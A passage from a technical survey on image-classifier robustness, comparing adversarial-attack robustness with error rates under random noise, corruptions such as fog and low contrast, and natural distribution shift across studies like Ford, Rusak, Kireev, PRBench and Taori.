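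|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.115 | 0.159 | 0.0035% |
| ImageNet panda, "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.247 | 0.189 | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 | 0.8% |

The inferred rate is 60 times too low for "frog", nine times too high for "miniature poodle", and about half the true rate in the last example, but the distances are never off by more than about 40%. For the first picture, Ford and colleagues print a flat-boundary distance of 0.081, which would fit an error rate of 2.1%, not 0.21%.

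The panda example also shows how much the measured distance to an error depends on the attack. PGD found the error at 0.189 when it had to produce one particular wrong label. When any wrong label counted, an attack found an error only 0.024 away, which the model labelled "indri". If the boundary at that distance were flat, the model would misclassify 38% of noisy copies. Ford and colleagues don't report how often noise produced the "indri" label.

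They also drew slices, which are flat cuts through the space of pictures, coloured by the label that the model assigns at each point. For the "frog" and "miniature poodle" examples, each slice passed through the clean picture, a noise error and a PGD error with the same wrong label. Both slices had a nearly straight boundary, with the two errors in one connected region. For another CIFAR-10 slice, they averaged many noise errors, which cancels the parts of the noise that vary from error to error but keeps any direction that the errors share. The average was itself an error, only 0.33 from the clean picture, although single noisy copies were typically 2.77 away. The noise errors around that picture must therefore have shared a direction, as they would with a flat boundary.

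A slice covers only two of 3,072 dimensions, and what appears in it depends on the points it is drawn through. In a slice through a clean picture and two noise errors, the boundary does not seem to come near the clean picture. Another slice, through a PGD error and a noise error with different wrong labels, lacked the simple half-space pattern.

### A digit classifier that breaks the pattern

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST classifier withstands small $\ell_\infty$ changes, but it is less accurate than an ordinary classifier in most kinds of noise. In Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.3$, Ford and colleagues measured its accuracy at 78.2%, against 96.9% for the ordinary model. In pepper noise, which blacks out random pixels, it scored 27.5% against 81.4%. It also did worse in noise confined to the 100 directions in which the digits vary most. It did better only when Ford and colleagues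 moved pixels at random, scoring 93.2% against 89.5%.

The likely reason is that MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so a network can learn to remove small changes by applying a threshold to each pixel. With a threshold at 0.5, for example, no change smaller than 0.5 to a pure black or white pixel has any effect, but Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$ pushes about 5% of such pixels across the threshold. The boundary of a model like this bends around the image like the sides of a box, so the half-space formula does not apply. An engineer who had only the adversarial result would have ranked this model above the ordinary one for noise as well.

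### Noise of the same length as the attack

Rossolini starts from a successful attack $\delta$ and asks how often a random change of the same length would also cause an error. The noise can be completely random or tilted towards the attack by an adjustable amount. Let $v=\delta/\|\delta\|_2$ be the direction of the attack and $r$ its length. Rossolini draws $\xi$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\kappa v$ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and rescales it to length $r$, an operation written $\Pi_r$. The directional perturbation risk is the probability that the result causes an error:

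$$\mathcal R(x;v,\kappa,r)=P_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(\kappa v,I)}\big[f(x+\Pi_r(\xi))\neq y\big].$$

At $\kappa=0$ the noise is no more likely to point in the attack's direction $v$ than in any other. As the concentration $\kappa$ grows, the draws gather around $v$ and the risk approaches the result of the attack. The random part of $\xi$ has length about $\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of input values, so noise with $\kappa$ well below $\sqrt D$ is still mostly random. Rossolini uses $\kappa^*=D^{1/4}$ as a reference value, which is nearly 20 for the ImageNet pictures and about 7 for CIFAR-10, and describes this choice as convenient rather than optimal.

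The main experiment used 2,000 ImageNet pictures, with 256 noise draws for each. One of the attacks was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step in the loss-raising direction and has a reputation as a weak attack. Another was Rossolini's own directional noisy attack, which looks for broad regions of failure. At each step it draws ten noisy changes tilted towards its current direction and averages the gradients there, which reduces the influence of any narrow pocket of errors. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, the results included these:

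| Attack | Attack success rate | Error rate of tilted noise at $\kappa^*$ | $\kappa$ needed for a 25% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 1.5% | 244 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 99.9% | 2.6% | 153 |
| FGSM | 92.9% | 9.4% | 52 |
| Directional noisy attack | 99.0% | 10.6% | 41 |

The attack with the highest success rate is the least informative about random noise. Increasing PGD from 5 to 20 steps makes it slightly more successful, but the errors it finds are even less typical of noise. Rossolini attributes this to PGD exploiting a very narrow range of directions. The three other ImageNet models gave similar results, with error rates between 0.9% and 1.9% for 20-step PGD at the same budget.

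The 1.5% is an error rate for noise already aimed loosely at a known error, and none of these figures is an error rate in ordinary random noise. At $\kappa^*$, tilted noise typically moves a picture towards the attack by only about 5% of the noise's length, but in 150,528 dimensions this is an enormous bias. Unbiased noise usually moves a picture within about 0.26% of the noise's length along any fixed direction, so the tilt amounts to nearly 20 standard deviations, which unbiased noise would reach less than once in $10^{80}$ draws.

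Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, noise and an attack have the "same length" when their largest change to any single value is the same. PGD and FGSM tend to change nearly every value by the full 4 brightness steps. The Gaussian noise reaches 4 steps only at its most extreme value and changes most values by less than one step. Its $\ell_2$ length is therefore between four and five times shorter than the attack's, which makes errors in noise rarer. But the attack still causes more errors than noise when their $\ell_2$ lengths are equal. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0, 20-step PGD succeeded on 99.9% of the pictures, while the model erred 5.3% of the time under noise at $\kappa^*$ and 12.8% of the time under the directional noisy attack.

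For noise without any tilt, Rossolini counted a picture as failed if even one of up to 700,000 draws caused an error. Far fewer pictures still failed under noise than under the attacks, except at large budgets. This way of counting makes noise look more harmful, since a picture with an error rate of one in 700,000 would fail more often than not over 700,000 draws.

Rossolini also checked whether pictures at least rank in the same order under tilted noise as under untilted noise. The two rankings agreed closely at $\kappa=2$ and less well at $\kappa=10$, and the rank correlation fell sharply as $\kappa$ rose, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. At $\kappa^*$ the correlation was still fairly high but had begun to drop quickly. These runs used large budgets, 16/255 for ImageNet with the $\ell_\infty$ norm. At 4/255, most pictures would probably have had no errors in 256 draws of untilted noise, leaving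 little to rank.

When the noise was only mildly tilted ($\kappa=5$), the model had usually given a low probability to the original label of pictures with a risk near 100%. Confidently labelled pictures had a risk near zero, although an attack might well succeed on them. At $\kappa=20$, high risks also occurred among more confident predictions, especially for ResNet-50, and at $\kappa=50$ among many of the most confident. Rossolini suggests that a model's confidence may still help to identify pictures at risk from noise, even though it is unreliable against an attacker.

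### One boundary can produce both results

For the small photograph discussed earlier, with a flat boundary 0.23 away, noise of typical length 5.54 causes an error 1% of the time. An attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 succeeds easily, but random noise of length 0.5 would cause an error less than once in $10^{100}$ draws. Ford and colleagues used long noise, with a typical length of 31.4 in their ImageNet slice, or 166 times the distance to the PGD error. Rossolini's noise was never longer than the attack. The half-space model therefore predicts frequent errors in Ford's 2019 experiments and hardly any in Rossolini's 2026 experiments.

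It also gives a prediction for tilted noise. Let $\rho=d/r$ be the distance to the boundary as a fraction of the attack's length. If the attack heads straight for a flat boundary, then

$$\mathcal R\approx\Phi\!\left(\kappa-\frac{\sqrt D\,\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right).$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 0.46 and the fraction is about 29, so noise at $\kappa^*\approx7$ still almost never causes an error. The error rate climbs from under 1% at $\kappa=26$ to about 99% at $\kappa=31$.

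Because this rise is so sudden, few individual pictures probably have a risk close to an average such as the 5.3% for PGD. On ImageNet with an $\ell_2$ budget, the formula gives a risk of 50% at $\kappa^*$ when the distance to the boundary is about a twentieth of the attack's length. Pictures much closer to the boundary would have a risk near 100%, and those much further away a risk near zero. The average would mainly reflect the share of pictures very close to the boundary. That fits the results on confidence, since when a model gives a label low confidence, another label has often scored nearly as high.

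In ResNet-50, the error rates under FGSM and PGD at $\kappa^*$ differ by a factor of six. A flat decision boundary does not explain this gap, because both attacks would then perturb the input in practically the same direction. The extra steps of PGD presumably follow bends in the boundary that random noise rarely reaches.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, and their attack succeeded on about 90% of the test pictures. They then tried 2,000 random changes to each of these vulnerable pictures, and counted the picture as failed if any one of them caused an error. With noise up to twice the length of the attack, 0.17% of the vulnerable pictures failed. At up to five times the length 2.6% failed, and at up to ten times 41% failed. On ImageNet pictures, which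 have far more dimensions, the figure for ResNet-50 was only 2.5% at up to ten times the length.

The half-space model predicts the trend but not the amounts. At ten times the attack's length, the formula gives about 3 failed CIFAR-10 pictures in 100,000. If the attack's distances to the nearest error were 60% too long, that could explain the 41%, but not the 2.6% at five times the length. Boundaries that curve around some of the pictures are another possible cause. In either case, an engineer who used these attack distances in the formula would have badly underestimated the errors in noise.

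### How much of the budget is adversarial

Robust accuracy is the same whether a picture has one adversarial change within the budget or many. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defence that removes 99% of the adversarial changes around every picture but still has zero robust accuracy. They wanted to measure the remaining set, but in a space of thousands of dimensions it is far too small to measure by drawing random changes and counting errors.

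To measure adversarial sparsity, researchers pick a random direction, let PGD search only within a given angle of it, and find the smallest angle at which the attack succeeds. The sparsity is the average of these angles over 100 directions, and a larger value suggests that adversarial changes are rarer. On CIFAR-10, with changes of $\ell_2$ length 0.5, an undefended ResNet-18 scored 0.180 radians, about 10 degrees. Adversarially trained models scored above 0.5 radians on the pictures that remained vulnerable. On ImageNet, with changes of length 1.0, an undefended ResNet-50 scored 0.194 radians.

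Errors can be very rare even when the angle is only ten degrees. With a flat boundary, an angle of 0.180 radians corresponds to an error at a distance of 0.09, and roughly one in $10^{23}$ changes of length 0.5 is adversarial. An attacker can start from almost any direction and find an error by turning slightly, while random noise of that length would practically never cause one. The angle also doesn't reliably indicate the size of the adversarial set. Olivier and Raj point out that if half of all possible changes were adversarial and lay together on one side, the angle would be zero from half of the directions but quite large from many of the others.

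Some researchers vary the budget instead. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends reporting robust accuracy as a curve over $\varepsilon$, though attacks can only estimate this curve. If boundaries were flat, the curve for the $\ell_2$ norm would give the distribution of distances $d$, and averaging $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$ over the pictures would give the average noise error rate. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, proposed a score that averages the model's worst-case confidence margin over a range of budgets. It measures how soon confidence collapses in the worst direction, not what share of directions lead to errors. The score can also move in the opposite direction from robust accuracy. When they left synthetic pictures out of the training data, robust accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack fell from 54.7% to 40.8% while the score rose from 0.46 to 0.56,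 which they attribute to overconfidence.

### Artificial noise and real disturbances

The noise in all these experiments is synthetic, and an error rate measured with it may not hold if the noise changes even slightly. Ford and colleagues found that a model trained on noisy pictures was 57% accurate at ImageNet-C's most severe level of Gaussian noise when they added the noise in memory, but 10% accurate on the published version of the test, which stores the noisy pictures as JPEG files. Nobody chose the compression to mislead the model, and people find the two versions hard to tell apart.

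Noise may also depend on the picture, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* distinguishes this case from noise with the same statistics for every input. Camera noise, for instance, varies with the brightness of the scene. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues that adversarial robustness is not necessarily a valid measure of robustness to changes that occur by chance or accident. Gaussian noise on a test picture is only a substitute for such changes. Rossolini's risk applies only to pictures that the model labels correctly when they are unaltered, so it can be zero for a model that mislabels many unaltered pictures.

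## Training experiments on whether one kind of robustness brings the other

Those studies measured models that had already been trained. In a training experiment, researchers train the same network twice on the same pictures, adding attacks or random noise in one run, and test both versions on disturbances that the added training did not target. If the adversarially trained version also makes fewer errors on noisy, blurred or foggy pictures, then errors under attack and errors on those pictures probably have a common cause in that network.

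The main experiments on corruption benchmarks date from 2019 to 2021. Their results look contradictory, since adversarial training raised the average score in some and lowered it in others. Some were also not well controlled, because the researchers compared a robust model that another group had published with an ordinary model from elsewhere.

### Gains in noise and losses in fog

In 2019 Ford and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions like those of ImageNet-C to the small CIFAR-10 photographs. One network had ordinary training, and another was Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model. Ford and colleagues trained the other two on noisy pictures, drawing $\sigma$ at random for each picture between zero and a maximum, which was 0.1 for one network and 0.4 for the other. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network labelled correctly.

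| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise up to 0.1 | Noise up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 74.7 |
| Shot noise (grain, as in low light) | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 84.6 |
| Fog, most severe level | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| Low contrast, most severe level | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 | 18.0 |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, but it improved accuracy on 8 of the 15 corruptions and lowered it on the other 7. The whole gain came from three types of noise and glass blur. Accuracy on glass blur rose from 51.1% to 80.2%, while average accuracy on the 11 corruptions outside this group fell from 83.4% to 81.9%.

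Whether adversarial training helps a user therefore depends on the operational profile. Suppose half of a camera's disturbed pictures have shot noise and the other half have speckle noise, a kind that is stronger in brighter areas. Going by Ford and colleagues' figures, adversarial training would cut the error rate on those pictures from 39% to 18%. If half had fog and the other half had low contrast, it would raise the error rate from 9% to 25%.

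For Gaussian noise, the two kinds of robustness improved together. Adversarial training and noise training each increased both the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find and the noise level at which the model errs 1% of the time. Adversarial training had more effect on the distance, and noise training on the noise level.

Ford and colleagues also tested defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective, including compressing the picture, reducing its number of brightness levels, and resizing it at random before classification. These defences had only masked the gradients. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have been an easy way to spot the problem. The test is imperfect, though, because Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier would have failed it despite withstanding small $\ell_\infty$ changes.

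Even a large gain in accuracy on noisy images can depend on details of the test, such as image compression. JPEG compression removed most of the gain that Ford and colleagues' ImageNet model got from training with noise. When the researchers added Gaussian noise in memory, noise training raised accuracy, averaged over all five severity levels, from 40.3% to 67.5%. On the published JPEG files, it raised accuracy only from 36.6% to 40.3%.

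### The opposite result on ImageNet

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that adversarially trained models did worse than standard ones on the corrupted pictures in ImageNet-C. A standard ResNet-50 labelled 39.2% of the pictures correctly and an adversarially trained one 29.1%. For the larger ResNet-152, the figures were 45.0% and 35.0%. The gap was largest for fog and low contrast. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 labelled only 4.6% of the foggy pictures correctly, compared with 49.1% for the standard model.

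Much of the overall loss probably comes from lower accuracy on clean photographs. In a separate test of the two ResNet-50 models, the standard one classified 75.2% of clean photographs correctly and the adversarially trained one 60.5%. On corrupted photographs, the standard model therefore kept 52% of its clean accuracy and the adversarially trained model 48%. In fog, however, the adversarially trained model kept less than a tenth of its clean accuracy.

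Training on random noise worked much better. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.5$ to half of the images. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at about 76%. The benchmark includes Gaussian noise, which inflates this gain, but accuracy on the non-noise corruptions also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%. Rusak and colleagues tested on the JPEG files, so noise training does not always cause the brittleness that Ford and colleagues found. The two groups used different networks, and Ford and colleagues trained theirs from scratch.

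The noise-trained model also became slightly harder to attack. The attacks used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.001, which is a quarter of one brightness step and far below the usual 4/255. At this budget, the model's robust accuracy was 28.1%, against 18.1% for the standard model and 58.5% for the adversarially trained one. Noise training achieved about a quarter of the gain from adversarial training.

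Rusak and colleagues also tried a compromise between attacks and random noise. In their method, the adversary cannot choose a change for each picture. It chooses a perturbation distribution $p_\phi$, and chance then picks the change:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big].$$

A small network generates the noise, independently for each pixel and always with the same total length. For the standard model, noise from this generator needed a median length of 16.2 to cause an error, compared with 39.0 for Gaussian noise. After training against the generator, the model could withstand Gaussian noise up to a median length of 136.7, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 51.1%. On corruptions that are not noise, such as blur and fog, its accuracy was 47.7%, barely more than the 47.1% from plain Gaussian training. Training against an adversary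 that must work through a distribution seems to improve robustness to random noise more than training against one that can choose each change.

### How the training budget changes the result

One reason for the disagreement is the perturbation budget used in training. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, pointed out that earlier studies had used public robust models without adjusting this budget. They trained ResNet-18 networks with several budgets and tested each on CIFAR-10-C. Ordinary training gave 74.5% accuracy. Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255 gave 82.7%, but with the usual 8/255 it gave 73.8%.

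Training against larger perturbations makes a model better at resisting attacks but lowers its ordinary accuracy, and beyond some point this loss outweighs the gain on corrupted pictures. Training at 1/255 lowered ordinary accuracy only from 95.1% to 93.3%. The model with the highest robust accuracy at 8/255 was not the most accurate on corrupted pictures.

The effect depends on more than the budget. Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained model, for which 8/255 was also the relevant budget, improved on nearly the same benchmark. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to the network and the training settings. The dataset matters too. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, even the best budget Kireev and colleagues found raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 47.7% with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, or to 48.4% with $\ell_2$.

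Kireev and colleagues also asked why adversarial training on CIFAR-10 beat their first version of noise training. Noise training reduces the average loss at the typical length of the noise but does not guarantee low loss for smaller changes. A model trained only on pictures with noise of $\sigma=0.05$ had its lowest loss at almost exactly that noise level, and did worse with both weaker and stronger noise. Adversarial training did not have this problem, because the attack can use changes of any size up to the allowed maximum.

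Leaving half of the training pictures clean, as Rusak and colleagues had done, raised the noise-trained model's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, above the 83.4% of the best adversarially trained model. The mix of clean and altered training pictures can therefore affect accuracy more than the choice between attacks and noise.

### Fine detail and broad patterns

Even with the best settings, every method that Kireev and colleagues compared did worse than ordinary training on the fog and low-contrast corruptions.

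Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Fourier analysis represents a picture as a sum of wave patterns, in which low-frequency waves make up the broad areas of light and dark and high-frequency waves make up fine texture and grain. They found that adversarial training and Gaussian noise training both improve accuracy on corruptions concentrated in the high frequencies and reduce it on corruptions concentrated in the low frequencies. A model that learns to ignore fine detail, where noise does most of its damage, must rely more on the broad pattern of light and dark, which fog and low contrast alter.

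This explanation fits the losses in fog and low contrast on both datasets and the gains in noise on CIFAR-10-C, but not Rusak and colleagues' results for noise on ImageNet-C. There, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy in Gaussian noise from 29.3% to 20.5% and left ResNet-152's almost unchanged at about 35%. The results for blur don't fit well either. Blur removes fine detail, so a model that has learned to do without it should cope better. On CIFAR-10-C, the adversarially trained model gained on three of the five kinds of blur, but on ImageNet-C, adversarial training cut ResNet-152's accuracy on out-of-focus pictures from 45.1% to 22.1%. Some of this may come from the model's lower ordinary accuracy, but so large a drop suggests that frequency is only part of the explanation.

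### Reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training can also change which parts of a picture a model uses. A spurious feature is one that correlates with the correct label in the training data but has no necessary connection with it, such as the water behind most photographs of ducks. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) proves for a linear model that adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget increases reliance on such features. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this happens only if the spurious features have a larger scale than the genuine ones.

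An invented example with two features shows why. Let $x_1$ describe the bird and $x_2$ the background, and suppose that both equal the target value $y$ in the training data. The model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. An $\ell_2$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ can move this prediction by $\varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$, which is $\varepsilon$ if all the weight is on the bird but only $0.71\varepsilon$ if each weight is one half. Adversarial training therefore favours the model that uses both features, although the bird alone is enough for a correct prediction. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can move the prediction by $\varepsilon(|w_1|+|w_2|)$, which is $\varepsilon$ in both cases. But if $x_2=2y$, a model can predict $y$ from the background alone with a weight of one half, and the attack can then move the prediction by only $\varepsilon/2$.

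The second model will make errors when it meets a duck on grass, even if no attacker has touched the picture. Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five datasets and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinarily trained ones did. Corruption benchmarks are unlikely to reveal this, because they keep the original backgrounds. (Taori and colleagues, who tested models on unmodified photographs, found that gains on synthetic corruptions do not necessarily carry over to them.)

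### PRBench

The most extensive evidence on random noise comes from PRBench, for which Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models themselves in 2025 rather than using public ones. They used seven datasets and ten network designs, from small convolutional networks to vision transformers, and compared six kinds of adversarial training with methods meant to improve probabilistic robustness directly. They tested the models with 100 random changes to each test picture at each of several noise levels.

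They concluded that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness as a by-product, often by more than the methods designed for that purpose. Training on random noise gave almost no protection against strong attacks. The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks, run here with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The noise changes each pixel value by a random amount up to the stated limit, with all amounts equally likely.

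| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Noise error rate, limit 8/255 | Noise error rate, limit 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 52.9% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 29.5% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.4% | 44.0% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

The hybrid method runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the error surrounded by the largest region of other errors. Like Rossolini's directional attack, it looks for errors that could occur by chance. Models trained this way were as accurate in noise as PGD-trained models and lost less accuracy on ordinary inputs, but each pass through the training data took 160 seconds, compared with 30 for PGD training and 3 for ordinary training.

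The noise error rates in the table count only pictures that the model labels correctly without noise. Zhang and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that a model which keeps giving the same wrong answer is not robust in any useful sense. That is a reasonable definition of robustness, but someone who uses the model also suffers the errors it makes on clean pictures. If those pictures are still misclassified in noise, as most of them probably are, the total error rates are roughly as follows:

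| Training | No noise | Noise limit 8/255 | Noise limit 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2% | 7.4% | 55.4% |
| Uniform random noise | 5.8% | 6.7% | 33.6% |
| PGD | 16.2% | 16.5% | 20.5% |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 13.7% | 13.9% | 17.6% |

Compared with ordinary training, PGD training cut the noise error rate to about a sixth in the milder noise but more than doubled the total error rate. In the stronger noise, which moves values by up to 31 brightness steps, it cut the total error rate by more than half. Adversarial training therefore helps users whose pictures are very noisy and harms those whose pictures are nearly clean. It changes from harmful to helpful somewhere between noise limits of 8/255 and 0.08.

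Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness. They tested only uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, so their evidence supports this only for noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. They did not test fog or loss of contrast, where adversarial training had done the most harm in the earlier experiments. They also used only 100 draws per picture, which is too few to measure error rates far below 1% on single pictures.

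### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) estimates how much accuracy on unaltered pictures models lose through adversarial training. It compares all 186 adversarially trained models from four sections of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, with ordinarily trained models. The gaps are averages in percentage points, and the last column includes only the models for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same network design. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

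| Dataset and attack budget | Robust models | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to the same network design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |

The last column is the better estimate of how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often use stronger designs. On CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ budget, the typical ordinary model of the same design was 96% accurate, so a loss of 7.9 points would roughly triple its error rate, from 4% to 12%. An engineer would accept that only if they expected a lot of noise or an attacker.

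These comparisons are not controlled experiments, because Bunzel took the accuracies of ordinary models from papers and model libraries that used various training methods. About a quarter of the robust models in the largest section were trained with extra data, which probably makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. For about half of all the models, he had no accuracy for the exact design and used that of a related one, though he reports the exact matches separately.

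Robust training reduces ordinary accuracy less than it used to. The average ordinary accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those of 2024, the latest in the ranking. Two of the 186 models each scored 0.4 points higher than their matched ordinary model. A future training method might improve robustness without reducing ordinary accuracy, and the total error rate in mild noise would then fall too.

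### Why a shared effect is not a measurement

A training method can improve two scores even if neither can be used to measure the other. Exercise may lower a person's blood pressure and strengthen their legs, but a doctor cannot work out blood pressure from leg strength. Adversarial training moves the model's decision boundary, changes the features it uses and lowers its ordinary accuracy. Each of these changes affects robust accuracy by a different amount than it affects the noise error rate.

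Zhang and colleagues' results for the ResNet-18 show that AutoAttack accuracy can be a poor predictor of the noise error rate. The model had an AutoAttack accuracy of zero after both ordinary training and noise training, but its noise error rate at the 0.12 limit was 53% after ordinary training and 30% after noise training. Among the six kinds of adversarial training, the two with the lowest AutoAttack accuracy (44.8% and 46.3%) had the lowest noise error rates. All six noise error rates were between 5.2% and 6.8%, so the order might change if someone repeated the training, but AutoAttack accuracy would not have helped an engineer choose among the six for robustness to noise.

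Training experiments also compare two models that differ only in their training, but an engineer assessing a finished model seldom has a second one to compare it with. If the supplier used adversarial training, the model probably makes fewer errors on pictures with pixel noise than the same network would have made without it, not counting errors it already makes on clean pictures. This is not certain, because the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested did worse in noise than the standard one. The engineer can measure how many errors remain with a noise test, which needs only random draws and is easier to run than a good attack.

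## Surveys of many models under natural distribution shift

The training experiments measured robustness to synthetic disturbances, but a classifier in use mostly receives unaltered pictures that come from different cameras, places or years than its training data. In 2020, Taori and colleagues examined whether robustness to synthetic changes predicts accuracy on such pictures. They tested 204 ImageNet models, most of them trained by other groups, under 213 conditions. Seventy-eight had standard training, and most of the others were trained with either a robustness method, such as adversarial training, or much more data.

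### Allowing for ordinary accuracy

Models that do well on ordinary test images usually also do well on new photographs and on corrupted images. Across models, accuracy on corrupted images will therefore correlate with accuracy on new photographs, even if resistance to corruption does not improve accuracy on the photographs.

Gu and colleagues reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy under colour changes and stability across the frames of a video. When Taori and colleagues adjusted for ordinary accuracy and used more carefully checked videos, they found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.5. One of their models was trained on pictures with altered colour saturation. Such pictures lowered its accuracy by 1 percentage point and an ordinary model's by 12. But on video frames, its accuracy fell by 18 points and the ordinary model's by 19.

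To separate robustness from accuracy, they compared each model with a trend. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the original test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the new one. They fitted a line to the standard models alone, after converting both accuracies to log-odds:

$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)}=a+b\,\log\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Here $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy on the new test set that one would expect from a standard model with ordinary accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model is its surplus over this expectation,

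$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

If $f'$ is the model that results from applying a robustness method to $f$, its relative robustness is the plain change in accuracy on the new test set,

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. Model A has an accuracy of 80% on the original test set and 75% on the new one, and model B has 90% and 76%. Suppose the trend predicts accuracies on the new set of 69% for A and 80% for B (these predictions are invented for illustration). Then A has an effective robustness of $75-69=+6$ points and B of $76-80=-4$. But if an engineer made A by applying a robustness method to B, the relative robustness of A is $75-76=-1$ point. A loses less accuracy than B on the new test set, but B still makes slightly fewer errors there. Taori and colleagues therefore count a method as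 useful only if both measures are positive.

### Attack results and new photographs

For ImageNetV2, the repeat of the original ImageNet test set, the trend fits the standard models with an $r^2$ that rounds to 1.00. Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to synthetic changes explains any departure from this trend. They averaged each model's accuracy over 38 corruptions and, separately, over four PGD attacks with small budgets ($\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255, and $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.1 and 0.5). Among the models without standard training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and at −0.05 with robustness to attacks. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, the correlations were −0.01 and −0.26.

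Their results for five versions of ResNet-50 show how far the measures can diverge:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Average accuracy on corruptions | Average accuracy under PGD | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 41.6% | 21% | −0.77 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0% | 45.6% | 44% | +0.21 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 62.4% | 32.4% | 60% | +0.53 |
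| DeepAugment and AugMix (varied synthetic distortions) | 75.8% | 58.3% | 34% | −0.08 |
| Much more data | 81.2% | 54.0% | 21% | +1.35 |

Adversarial training nearly tripled accuracy under PGD, but it raised effective robustness by only 1.3 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 14 points. The model with the highest accuracy under PGD had the lowest accuracy on new photographs. The model trained on much more data had the highest effective robustness, although it was no harder to attack than the standard model.

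More training data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and its effect was small and unreliable. EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained with 300 million additional images, lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while the trend predicted a loss of 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same images was 0.23 points less accurate than the trend predicted.

Some single corruptions were better predictors than the average. Accuracy on brightened pictures had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But training a ResNet-50 on brightened pictures changed its effective robustness by less than 0.1 points, so brightness robustness probably doesn't make a model do better on new photographs.

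### Video frames and drawings

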